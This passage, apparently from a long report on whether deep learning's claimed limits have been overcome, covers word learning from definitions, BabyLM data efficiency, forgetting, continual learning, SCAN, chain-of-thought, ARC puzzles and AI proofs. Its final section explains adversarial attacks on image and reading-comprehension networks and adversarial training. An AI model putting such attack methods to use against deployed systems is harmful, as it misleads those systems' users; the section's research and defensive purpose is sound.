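The model learned the meaning of "sister", the idea of age and the order of the numbers during pretraining. The definition adds only how to combine them. When the defined word appears again in the question, attention heads can retrieve what followed it the first time, including the two age limits. The model then has to compare each sister's age with both limits, which rules out Bea and Dina and leaves Carla. Induction heads help explain how the model links the word back to its definition, but comparing the ages takes other parts of the network that Olsson and colleagues did not trace.

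Marcus added a subtler inference, that a listener's parents probably no longer have any schmisters. If Ana's mother is 50, a schmister of hers would have to be at least 29 years younger. Such an age gap between sisters is possible but rare, and this fact is not in the definition.

GPT-3 could already do a simple version of this. Brown and colleagues gave it definitions of made-up words and asked it to use each one in a sentence. It produced five plausible sentences in a row, including one about playing a "Gigamuru", defined as a Japanese musical instrument. For "screeg", meaning to swing a sword at something, it invented the past tense "screeghed". This was an unscored demonstration, and using a word in a sentence is easier than deciding which cases the word covers.

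Users of current models often rely on the harder skill, for example when they define an abbreviation or a house rule at the start of a prompt and expect the model to apply it. A fair test today would need a newer word than "schmister", but it is easy to make one up. The recent results on SimpleBench and Google DeepMind's exam of easy questions also came from models that received new questions in a prompt. The limitation on few-shot adaptation gave way for tasks that someone can explain in writing, and the comparison of GPT-3's eight sizes is unusually good evidence that larger pretraining was the main cause.

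### How many words a child needs

Models can learn from a few examples in a prompt only because they have already trained on far more language than a child hears. Children hear between 2 and 7 million words a year and fewer than 100 million by age 13, according to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025). Modern language models train on a thousand to ten thousand times as many. At 7 million words a year, a child would need more than 140,000 years to hear a trillion.

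The BabyLM Challenge, which began in 2023, is a competition to train the best language model on no more words than a child might encounter. Entrants can use up to 100 million words, or up to 10 million in a stricter category. The standard training text includes speech to children, other conversations, children's books and film subtitles.

The winning models of the first challenge outscored models trained on trillions of words, including Meta's Llama 2, on the organisers' tests. But the models also differed in design. The winners were similar to BERT, which predicts missing words from the text on both sides, while Llama 2 predicts each word from only the text before it. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) found that models of BERT's type generally do better on grammar tests. One trained on 10 million words scored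 80% on the main test, while a model with GPT-2's design scored 75% after training on 100 million.

That test, BLiMP, consists of 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail, such as "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks". A model passes an item if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability. The best BabyLM models trained on 10 million words scored 81%, so most of the grammar that BLiMP measures takes little text to learn. The best models trained on 100 million words scored 86%, which closed about half of the remaining gap to individual people, who agree with the official answers nearly 90% of the time.

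The difference was larger on rarer constructions. To turn "the boy who is smiling can swim" into a question, an English speaker moves "can", which belongs to the main clause, rather than "is", which comes first. Children learn to do this, but models trained on up to 100 million words barely beat chance on such questions. Marcus's complaint about clauses inside clauses still holds for models trained on about as much language as a child hears.

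The comparison favours the models in one way, because a BabyLM model can go through its text repeatedly, while a child hears each sentence once. The first two challenges did not limit the number of passes, and the third allowed ten, so a model with a budget of 100 million words could process a billion. The comparison may also be unfair to the models, since children can see and touch things and talk to people. Attempts to supply some of what the models lack have mostly been disappointing. In the second challenge, no entry that combined text with pictures beat the organisers' own baseline. Feeding the text in order of difficulty seldom helped, and training on speech to children had no consistent advantage over training on Wikipedia. Better network designs and training methods helped more.

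Wilcox (2025), one of the organisers, concluded that a model can learn robust generalisations about language from a human-sized dataset, though not yet in a human-like way. Bazin and colleagues are less impressed because no model trained on 100 million words or fewer consistently matches people on any of the grammar tests they reviewed. They estimate that children need about 50 million words by the age of five, when their grammar is much like an adult's. Yearly figures from Warstadt and colleagues imply 10 to 35 million by that age. On either estimate, children need fewer words than the models had.

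Training on a child-sized amount of text also fails to produce in-context learning, the ability that made GPT-3 famous. In *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) considered replacing fine-tuning with prompts in the evaluation, but found that the models had seen too little data for robust in-context learning. They cited Olsson and colleagues' finding that induction heads appear only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, roughly 18 to 35 times the challenge's 100-million-word budget. The threshold probably varies with how a model is trained. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025), for example, found that the heads emerge more slowly when training texts are longer.

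So a model can learn "schmister" from one sentence, but only after reading more text than a person could in many lifetimes. Its sample efficiency is still poor compared with a child's, and scale has mainly made that matter less, because one expensive round of pretraining can serve millions of users if enough text exists. The weakness is more serious where data is scarce, as it is for robots.

### Why networks forget

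A model retains what it learns from a prompt only while the prompt is in its context. Learning something permanently requires changing the model's parameters, which can degrade what it learned before. Researchers have known since 1989 that a network trained on one task and then on another may lose its ability to do the first, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

Forgetting happens because the same connections in a network contribute to many skills, and training on task B adjusts them without protecting their role in task A. For example, a network that recognises cats and dogs with 90% accuracy might drop to 45% on them after learning ships and lorries. Preventing all change would preserve the old skill but make it impossible to learn a new one, a trade-off researchers call the stability–plasticity dilemma.

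Pretraining largely avoids the problem by mixing subjects such as law, cookery and computer code throughout training, so the model develops these skills together. At work, however, tasks come in sequence. An assistant might spend March on tax returns and April on a house move, and it would need to learn about the move without forgetting the tax rules.

In *The Importance of Being Lazy*, Graldi, Breccia and colleagues (2025) tested whether bigger networks forget less when trained on a series of tasks. Earlier studies had contradicted each other. One found that size helped only pretrained networks, another that wider networks (those with more units in each layer) forgot less even without pretraining, and a third that this advantage disappeared with longer training. Graldi and colleagues trained image networks while controlling both their width and how much each network reorganised its features,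 the internal patterns it uses to recognise things.

When all the images were available at once, wider networks did better, as did networks that reorganised more. When the networks learned tasks one after another, extra width reduced forgetting only if it also made them reorganise less. Beyond a certain amount of reorganisation, forgetting rose sharply and extra width no longer helped. An intermediate amount of reorganisation worked best, and that amount was lower when the tasks were very different from each other.

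These were small image classifiers, and a pretrained language model may behave differently because it already has useful features and needs to change them less. But language models do forget when their training data shifts a lot, and Graldi and colleagues say it is still an open question whether scale alone can reduce forgetting. Forgetting has not shown the smooth improvement with size that GPT-3 showed on scrambled words.

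### Learning on the job

In a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, host Dwarkesh Patel argued that companies could not use language models as they use employees, mainly because the models lacked continual learning. Patel had spent over a hundred hours trying to get models to tidy transcripts, choose clips and help write essays, and rated them five out of ten at these jobs. A human editor might start at the same level but, unlike the models, would improve by noticing mistakes and learning what the audience liked.

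Patel compared using models to teaching the saxophone by sending each pupil away after one mistake and giving the next pupil written notes. Nobody could learn to play well from reading the notes, however good they became. Patel thought that without progress on this problem, AI would replace fewer than a quarter of white-collar jobs, even if developers collected much more data on each task.

The essay also contains evidence that models partly have the ability it describes as missing. When Patel wrote an essay with a model and replaced its bad paragraphs, the model's suggestions became good after about four paragraphs. This improvement came from in-context learning and was lost when the session ended.

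Several workarounds aim to preserve what a model learns during a session. One is a longer context, which lets the session continue. GPT-3 could take in about 1,400 words, but by 2025 some commercial models accepted a million tokens, or about 700,000 words, roughly what a child hears in one to four months. An assistant can also save notes in one session and read them in the next. Patel doubted that notes could capture skills that are hard to put into words. Even in programming, which is mostly text, Anthropic's coding assistant would sometimes undo an improvement that had taken effort to make, because its summary of the session had left out the reason for the change.

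Retraining does not depend on notes. A co-author of *AI 2027*, a scenario about the near future of AI, replied to Patel that developers could fine-tune a model on its recent work every week and eventually every day. This would be a clumsy form of continual learning, but useful until something better came along. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt made a more basic objection. People at work often notice that something went well or badly and adjust, which resembles reinforcement learning. In Greenblatt's view, models are worse at this because they judge their own work less reliably and learn less from each experience, but these are differences of degree and were shrinking.

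Greenblatt replied that continual learning depends on sample efficiency. An editor may get only a few comments a week, so weekly retraining will not make a model good at the job if it needs thousands of corrections to learn what a person learns from three. Greenblatt expected developers to get around this by using more computation and having the AI build its own practice tasks. For Patel's podcast jobs, Greenblatt thought ordinary fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would probably be enough. Forgetting is another obstacle, but developers can reduce it by mixing old examples with new ones.

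The two sides disagreed more about timing than about what was missing. Patel gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as a person by 2032, while *AI 2027* gave the same odds for the end of 2028. (Patel has since shortened his broader forecasts.) Judged against a worker who keeps improving, models still lacked continual learning. Most of the evidence dates from 2025, so this verdict is less secure than the others. Patel suggested a good test, hiring an AI video editor and seeing whether, after six months, it understands the channel and its audience as well as a human editor would.

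## Can models recombine what they know and solve unfamiliar problems?

A person who has just learned what a "schmister" is can understand "two tall schmisters" and "my schmister's bicycle" without having heard either phrase before. Cognitive scientists call this ability to understand new combinations of familiar parts compositional generalization. The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that nothing about a neural network guarantees it, because a network learns associations, which may hold for familiar cases but fail for new ones. In 2017 two researchers invented a small language to test whether this argument still applied to modern networks.

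### The SCAN commands

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, called the language SCAN. Its 13 words form 20,910 commands, and each command translates into exactly one sequence of actions. Take "jump around left twice and walk opposite right thrice":

1. "Jump around left" means turning left and jumping, four times over: LTURN JUMP LTURN JUMP LTURN JUMP LTURN JUMP. That is 8 actions.
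2. "Twice" repeats those, which makes 16.
3. "Walk opposite right" means turning right twice and then walking: RTURN RTURN WALK. That is 3 actions.
4. "Thrice" makes 9 of them.
5. "And" puts the two parts in order, for a total of 25 actions.

Anyone who knows what each word does can translate every command in the language. Lake and Baroni trained many versions of the networks then commonly used for language, which read a sentence one word at a time. When they trained on a random 80% of the commands and tested on the rest, the best network translated 99.8% of the test commands correctly. Even a network trained on only 4% of the commands translated about 93% of the new ones correctly.

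The results were very different when Lake and Baroni split the commands by length, training networks on every command that needs up to 22 actions and testing them on those that need 24 to 48. The best score was 20.8%. Length was only part of the difficulty. *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation* (2020) points out that about 80% of the test commands contain a pattern such as "walk around left thrice", which takes 24 actions by itself and so never occurs in training. The networks therefore had to combine "around" and "thrice" in a new way as well as produce longer answers. When Lake and Baroni gave the networks the correct length of each answer, the best score rose to only 60.2%.

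They also trained networks on the word "jump" by itself, while showing them the other verbs in every kind of command. When tested on "jump twice" and thousands of similar commands, the best network translated 1.2% correctly. After training on 32 different commands containing "jump", a network could translate 88.4% of the others, so it could generalise, but it needed far more examples than a person would.

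Marcus's 1997 network failed in much the same way. It had learned to copy even numbers but answered 14 when given 15. Each binary digit had its own output unit, so learning to copy the other digits did not help the network copy the last one, just as learning "run twice" did not help Lake and Baroni's networks with "jump twice". Marcus found that adding units or layers did not help, nor did showing the network odd numbers beforehand in a different context.

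A current language model can copy the number 15, but it was trained on many examples of odd numbers being copied. Its success is therefore weak evidence that it could extend a rule to a kind of case missing from its training.

### What solved SCAN

Increasing model size alone did little to improve results on tests of this kind. *Evaluating the Impact of Model Scale for Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing* (2022) compared models of different sizes on translating sentences into formal instructions. With ordinary fine-tuning, larger models were no better at new combinations, and sometimes worse. Larger models did better when learning from examples in the prompt, but they usually still performed worse than smaller fine-tuned models.

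Changing the prompt made a much bigger difference. In *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Zhou, Schärli and colleagues showed a version of GPT-3 how to split a SCAN command into shorter ones. "Look around right thrice" became "look right", "look around right" and finally the full phrase. The model translated the shortest piece first and used each answer to work out the next. It got 99.7% of the length test right, compared with 16.7% when the prompt contained only commands and their translations. Contamination is an unlikely explanation, because a model that had memorised the answers should have scored well with either prompt.

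Zhou and colleagues helped the model a good deal by working out how to split the commands, choosing examples that covered every word, and letting it write "LOOK * 2" instead of repeating the action. An older version of GPT-3 scored 60.7% with the same method, so the model's quality mattered too.

Another solution was to train a network specifically to combine familiar parts in new ways. Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, trained a small transformer on 100,000 miniature languages, each with its own invented words and rules. For each language, the network saw some examples and had to translate new phrases. This approach, called meta-learning, reduced the error rate on the "jump" test to 0.22%, but the network still got every command in the length test wrong.

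People aren't perfect at this either. Lake and Baroni gave 25 people a similar task with made-up words, and 80.7% of their answers followed the rules. The figure was 72.5% for answers longer than any they had studied. So the human standard is lower than one might expect from Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument, although people's accuracy dropped far less on longer answers than the networks' did on SCAN.

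Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues re-examined the method in *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks* (2026) and found that the network had learned less than its scores implied. It scored 95.2% on new languages, but most of the test questions had short, familiar structures. Its accuracy fell from 98.4% on two-word phrases to 64.5% on eight-word phrases, even though all these lengths were within its training range. On nine-word phrases, accuracy was 16.3%. The network had also learned to stop after eight symbols, and it almost always did so even when the correct answer was longer. Doubling its width added only about two percentage points.

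The variety of the training data seems to matter more than its amount. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) found that image models' accuracy fell by 27% to 95% on unseen combinations. Extra data of the same kind was not enough to fix this, but a wider range of concepts helped. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) similarly reports, in a review of earlier work, that bigger models and more data can produce generalization to new combinations if the training covers the possibilities well enough, though even good coverage does not always suffice.

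### Reasoning in writing

Zhou and colleagues' method is a chain-of-thought technique, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. A transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, so a model that answers immediately must fit the whole calculation into one pass. If it first writes "jump around left is 8 actions", that result is in the text, and the model can use it to work out the next step.

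*Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) describes a test similar to the "jump" test. Researchers taught models operations such as reversing or rotating a sequence, but excluded one of them from all the multi-step examples. Models that wrote out their steps could still use that operation in nine-step problems, while models that answered directly did consistently badly.

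At first, people had to prompt models to reason in this way. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which had learned to do so through reinforcement learning, mainly on mathematics and coding problems whose answers a program can check. Because the program grades only the final answer, nobody has to write a worked solution, and the model can learn useful habits on its own, such as checking a result or abandoning a bad approach.

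This training also gave developers a new way to improve a model's answers without making the model larger. They can increase inference compute, which is the computation a trained model uses on a single problem. A model that reasons in writing can write for longer, or make several attempts and choose the most common answer. Both methods make each answer more expensive.

### Altered questions and longer puzzles

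Sceptics replied that models were only imitating reasoning. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple rewrote school mathematics problems to test whether models had learned the method or memorised the questions. Changing the names and numbers lowered the accuracy of some small models but hardly affected GPT-4o. Adding irrelevant remarks did more harm, lowering the accuracy of o1-preview by 17.5 percentage points and that of the weakest models by far more. In one problem, someone picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, and five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The answer is 190, but some models subtracted the five small kiwis.

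The study found a real weakness, because a model that understood the question would have ignored the size of the kiwis. However, it did not test people, and schoolchildren also tend to assume that every number in a problem matters. The leading models have since become much more robust, judging by how consistently they answered the varied questions in Google DeepMind's exam.

Another Apple study, *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), attracted more attention. Shojaee and colleagues gave reasoning models puzzles that could be made steadily longer. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of discs between three pegs without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With *n* discs, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 7 discs take 127 moves and 10 take 1,023. The models solved small versions but failed completely beyond a certain size. Near that size, they also wrote less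 reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving them the method for solving the puzzle did not help.

Alex Lawsen's reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), pointed out that the longest solutions would not fit within the models' output limits and that some of the study's river-crossing puzzles had no solution. When Lawsen asked models for a program that would solve the Tower of Hanoi, instead of a list of moves, they wrote a correct one. These points explain the most dramatic failures, but not the failures on solvable puzzles of moderate length.

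A small error rate per move could account for many of the remaining failures. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time will complete 127 moves in a row 88% of the time, but 1,023 moves only 36% of the time. That is poor for a machine following a known method, but it doesn't show that the model lacks the method. A figure later added to *seqBench* (2025), another study of many-step puzzles, shows that GPT-5 failed in the same pattern as earlier models.

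Studies from 2026 find weaker versions of the problem in newer models. Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, selected graduate-level science questions that Claude Opus 5 had answered correctly in all three attempts. When they put ten of these unrelated questions in the same prompt, its accuracy fell by about seven percentage points, even though the prompt was far below the model's length limit.

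Li and colleagues traced the errors to how models divide their reasoning among questions. In the open models they studied, the reasoning per question typically shrank in proportion to *k*^−0.54, where *k* is the number of questions in the prompt. With ten questions, each gets 10^−0.54, or about 29%, of the reasoning it would get alone. The models still answer easy questions correctly but fail on hard ones. Asking the hard questions separately avoids most of the loss, so the models have the ability to answer them but use too little reasoning on them when the prompt contains many questions.

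Counting is a more persistent limitation. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, gave 205 models a string of identical items and asked how many there were. The typical model lost count after 50, and the best reached 627. Turning on reasoning did not help the median model, even though it produced 224 times as much text. Notes help when a model can tie them to a place in the problem, such as the third move or the second clause, but a string of identical items has no such places. Two models could not copy the string accurately beyond a few hundred items, which would make it hard for them to give it to a program to count.

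For most long tasks, however, software can do the work of Zhou and colleagues' handwritten prompts. In *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026) had a model write code that splits a long task into pieces, sends each piece to a fresh copy of a model and combines the results. Each copy then sees only a short, familiar problem. After reinforcement learning on short tasks, this system also improved on tasks 2 to 64 times as long, and it improved more than the same model did without the software.

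Zhang and colleagues call their system neurosymbolic, meaning it joins a neural network to explicit programs. Marcus recommended such a combination in 2018, so a critic could fairly count the system's success as support for the original diagnosis. But the network writes the program itself, which few critics expected.

*Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026) warns that many positive results for models that answer directly may come from tests whose "new" combinations were not really new. It also found that accuracy fell as test problems became less like the training examples, whether or not models wrote out their steps. Models have therefore partly overcome their weakness in compositional generalization. They can pass the original SCAN test, but length and novelty still reduce their accuracy in later tests and in ordinary prompts. The improvement came from combining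 scale with other methods, mainly writing out steps and dividing up problems.

### Chollet's puzzles

François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, thought that most tests rewarded skills a developer could give a model with enough training data. In 2019 he published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, a set of puzzles that each follow a different rule. A typical puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The first grid in each pair might contain grey bars of various heights, and the second the same bars with the tallest turned blue and the shortest red. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, getting every square right. The puzzles need no knowledge beyond basics such as objects, counting and symmetry.

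People find this fairly easy. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report from the foundation that now runs the tests, two people scored 97% and 98% on the hidden puzzles of the first version, ARC-AGI-1. Machines improved slowly at first. The winner of the first public contest, in 2020, solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles with hand-written search software. The language model GPT-3 scored 0%, and GPT-4o scored 5% four years later. In December 2024, an early version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% when it used 172 times as much computation.

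Comparing three released OpenAI models helps separate the effect of pretraining from that of reasoning. GPT-4.5, which had more pretraining than GPT-4o but no training in long reasoning, scored about 10% on ARC-AGI-1. The released version of o3, whose pretraining loss was almost the same as GPT-4o's, scored 53% at its medium setting. So more pretraining added about 5 points, and reinforcement learning with longer reasoning added nearly 50. Pretraining still matters because reinforcement learning can only strengthen attempts that the pretrained model can already produce.

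ARC-AGI-2, a harder version, came out in March 2025. At least two people had solved each puzzle, though not necessarily the same people each time. Chollet and colleagues reported in *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) that o3 had scored 3%. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, cited this result, among others, as strong enough evidence against human-level AI arriving very soon, because progress on such problems had been slow or non-existent. Eighteen months later, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize figures quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

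The third version replaced the grids with small games that come without instructions. A player has to find out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. People can solve every game. These are some of the scores since the launch:

| Date (2026) | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best model at launch | under 1% | – |
| Mid-year | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | – |
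| August | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | – |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The two setups differ in what a model can remember. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The adapted setup uses OpenAI's own software, which keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses the older parts of a long session. A model in the standard setup might work out on move 12 that a lever rotates the bridge, fail to write that down, and have to rediscover it on move 13.

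That summer, OpenAI and ARC Prize disagreed about which setup was fair. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports OpenAI's argument that a benchmark always measures the surrounding software along with the model. ARC Prize replied that the only fair way to compare models was to use the same interface for all of them, and it now publishes both scores. The adapted setup seems more appropriate for comparing models with people, because human players could remember their own reasoning. The standard score better shows whether a model can identify which of its discoveries it will need later.

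In the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra also learned quickly. It used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, so it did not solve the games by trying everything. But ARC Prize's highest-scoring run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games, compared with about $13 for a person's attempt.

The causes of the 2026 gains are less clear than those of the 2024 gains. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% in the adapted setup with its reasoning set to "none", so it did not need long deliberation to play well, but it had already been trained with reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits work on both pretraining and reinforcement learning, and pretraining losses had begun to fall much faster that year. Developers may also have trained on similar games once the format was public.

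Scale combined with other methods enabled models to work out the rules of unfamiliar puzzles, which they previously could not do. ARC Prize does not treat this result as proof of human-level intelligence, because its games are small and predictable and have definite goals.

### Finding proofs

Cremer's experts listed finding mathematical proofs among the things deep learning could not do. A new proof is a demanding test of recombination because mathematicians usually build one by combining known techniques in a new way. If the problem was open, the answer cannot have been in the training data. A proof-checking program such as Lean can verify every step, so a plausible argument with a gap will not pass.

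In July 2025 several models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best high-school students. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes this as the tipping point, but notes that such problems are puzzles with known answers. By August 2026 OpenAI had results on ten open research problems. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes the company's estimate that finding the solutions took about $2,000 worth of tokens.

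Solving harder problems could require far more inference compute. In September OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, or about a century of work for one agent. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. The dispute leaves unclear how much of the idea came from the model, but it doesn't affect whether the proof is correct.

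A few famous cases could mislead, and so could a count of every problem marked as solved. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that a website tracking the questions of the mathematician Paul Erdős changed 111 of them from open to solved between January 2024 and August 2025, in some cases because someone had found an old solution. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), the LessWrong writer djbinder looked instead at the 100 open problems that papers mention most, where an overlooked solution is much less likely. Mathematicians and AI systems had resolved 32 of them in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025. The record for a single year had been four.

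djbinder found no sign that these AI results came disproportionately from searching for counterexamples, which can require more patience than insight. Among the 300 most-mentioned problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade.

The effect on mathematics as a whole is less clear. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, judges that mathematical discovery has probably sped up but finds the value of the extra work hard to measure. In some areas, researchers were submitting twice as many papers as they had less than a year earlier, but a paper count does not distinguish important theorems from routine ones. Still, the experts had complained that deep learning could not find proofs at all, and that limitation gave way. As with the puzzles, larger pretraining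 helped, but models learned to search for proofs through reinforcement learning on answers that a program could check. They also needed a great deal of inference compute to find the hardest proofs.

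## Can small deliberate changes still fool neural networks?

Most AI tests measure a model's accuracy on questions chosen without that model in mind. An attacker instead searches for an input that the model gets wrong. In the 2010s such searches almost always succeeded against image networks, often by changing a photograph too slightly for people to notice. In 2018 Marcus cited such errors as a reason not to trust deep learning's answers.

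Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example, and for images the term has an exact definition. A network receives a photograph as a list of numbers *x*, one for each colour value of each pixel. The attacker adds a second list, δ, in which no number may be larger than a small limit ε in either direction. Within that limit, the attacker looks for the δ that makes the network's loss as large as possible:

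$$\max_{|\delta_i| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\; x + \delta,\; y)$$

Here θ stands for the network's parameters and *y* for the correct label. Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten categories such as "cat" and "truck". The usual limit for these images is 8/255, so each colour value can change by at most about 3% of its range.

### How small changes add up

The term "adversarial example" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They altered photographs that the 2012 ImageNet network had recognised correctly so that it labelled them as ostriches. They found an adversarial example for every image they tried, in every network they studied. Random noise did far less damage. When they added so much noise to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, a network still got about half of them right. Deliberate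 changes less than a tenth as large reduced its accuracy to zero.

Some of the altered images also fooled networks with a different design or different training examples. Depending on the pair of digit-reading networks, 2% to 87% of the images made to fool one also fooled the other. An attacker can therefore prepare an image on one network and use it against another, and the weakness cannot be just an accident of one network's training.

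The best-known early explanation came from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Take a very simple model that multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. If the attacker raises every input that has a positive weight by ε, and lowers every input that has a negative weight by ε, all the changes push the score the same way. The total shift is

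$$\varepsilon \sum_{i=1}^{n} |w_i| = \varepsilon\, m\, n$$

where *n* is the number of inputs and *m* is the average size of a weight, ignoring its sign. With 1,000 inputs, an average weight of 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the shift is 0.01 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 1.0. That would reverse a decision the model had made by a margin of 0.8, although no input moved by more than 0.01. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically shift the score by only about 0.03. The effect also grows with the number of inputs. A photograph of the size many ImageNet networks use has 150,528 colour values, and with the same average weight the shift would be about 150.

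Goodfellow and colleagues argued that designers make neural networks behave almost linearly because such networks are easier to train. To test this, they used back-propagation to work out which way to move each pixel, then altered the image in a single step. A good digit-reading network got 89.4% of the altered digits wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that networks behave less linearly in the direction of an attack than in a random direction, the opposite of what this theory assumes. The sum still shows how thousands of invisible changes can have a large combined effect, but it does not fully explain why real networks are so fragile.

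### A turtle and a quarterback

*Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) showed that adversarial changes to a physical object can fool a neural network from many angles. Earlier adversarial examples often stopped working when photographed from a new angle, so for a few years it seemed possible that they were only a laboratory problem. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues chose a pattern that worked on average over many simulated angles, distances and lighting conditions, printed it on a plastic turtle and took 100 photographs. An ImageNet network labelled the turtle a rifle in 82 of them, something else wrong in 16 and a turtle in two, though it had recognised an unaltered print every time. It labelled a similarly altered baseball an espresso in 59 photographs out of 100.

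Text needs a different kind of attack, because changing even one word can change what a sentence means. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, instead added a sentence to the end of a passage. One passage said that John Elway won Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38, and a system correctly named Elway when asked which quarterback was 38 in that game. The system changed its answer to Jeff Dean after Jia and Liang added that quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV".

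Across sixteen published systems, the average score, with partial credit for answers that overlap with the right one, fell from 75% to 36%. People's scores fell from 92.6% to 79.5%, but both results count only the worst outcome among up to five versions of each passage, which penalises occasional slips. With a single randomly chosen sentence, people lost 3.4 points and the systems lost about 29.

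Jia and Liang pointed out that the image networks were too sensitive to changes that meant nothing, whereas the reading systems they tested were not sensitive enough to changes that altered the meaning, such as 37 for 38 or "Champ Bowl" for "Super Bowl". Some models in Apple's 2024 study showed much the same weakness when an irrelevant detail about kiwis misled them.

### Training against an attacker

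One defence is to train the network on attacked images labelled with the right answers. Goodfellow and colleagues tried this with their one-step attack, and the error rate on attacked digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on digits with random noise of the same size added left the error rate between 86% and 90%, because random changes rarely push in the harmful direction.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, turned adversarial training into a precise goal:

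$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{|\delta_i| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\; x + \delta,\; y)\Big]$$

The maximum is the attacker's task, to find the most damaging change to each image. The minimum is the developer's task, to find parameters that keep the average loss low even after those changes. Training alternates between the two:

1. The program moves each pixel of a training image slightly in the direction that raises the loss.
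2. It repeats this several times and pulls back any pixel that has moved by more than ε.
3. It adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the loss on the altered image, then goes on to the next one.

If the search in the first two steps always found the worst allowed change, a low loss would guarantee that no allowed change does much harm. Nobody can check every change, so Mądry and colleagues restarted the search from 100,000 random points for several images. It reached a similar loss almost every time, which suggests that searches of this type are unlikely to find anything much worse. But measured robust accuracy, the share of test images that a network still gets right under attack, is always an upper limit, because a better attack may lower it.

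Their best network correctly classified 89% of attacked handwritten digits and 46% of attacked CIFAR-10 images. Small networks that could classify ordinary images lacked the capacity to classify attacked ones too. The protection applies only to the kind of change used in training. A network trained to withstand changes of up to 8/255 per colour value may still fail on larger ones, or on an object with a new pattern painted on it.

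### Rival explanations

Researchers have proposed several causes for this fragility, with different implications for scale. Larger training sets should help if the cause is a lack of data, but if fragile networks are using real patterns in the data, they will only learn those patterns better from more of the same data.

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) supported the first idea in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* by proving that, even in a simple setting, learning to classify robustly can take many more examples than learning to classify ordinary inputs, whatever the training method. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, made the shortage look less serious. A developer can check whether a network gives the same answer before and after a small change without knowing the right answer, so much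 of the extra data needs no labels. However, *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) cites a proof that more data can widen the gap in accuracy on ordinary inputs between robust networks and standard ones.

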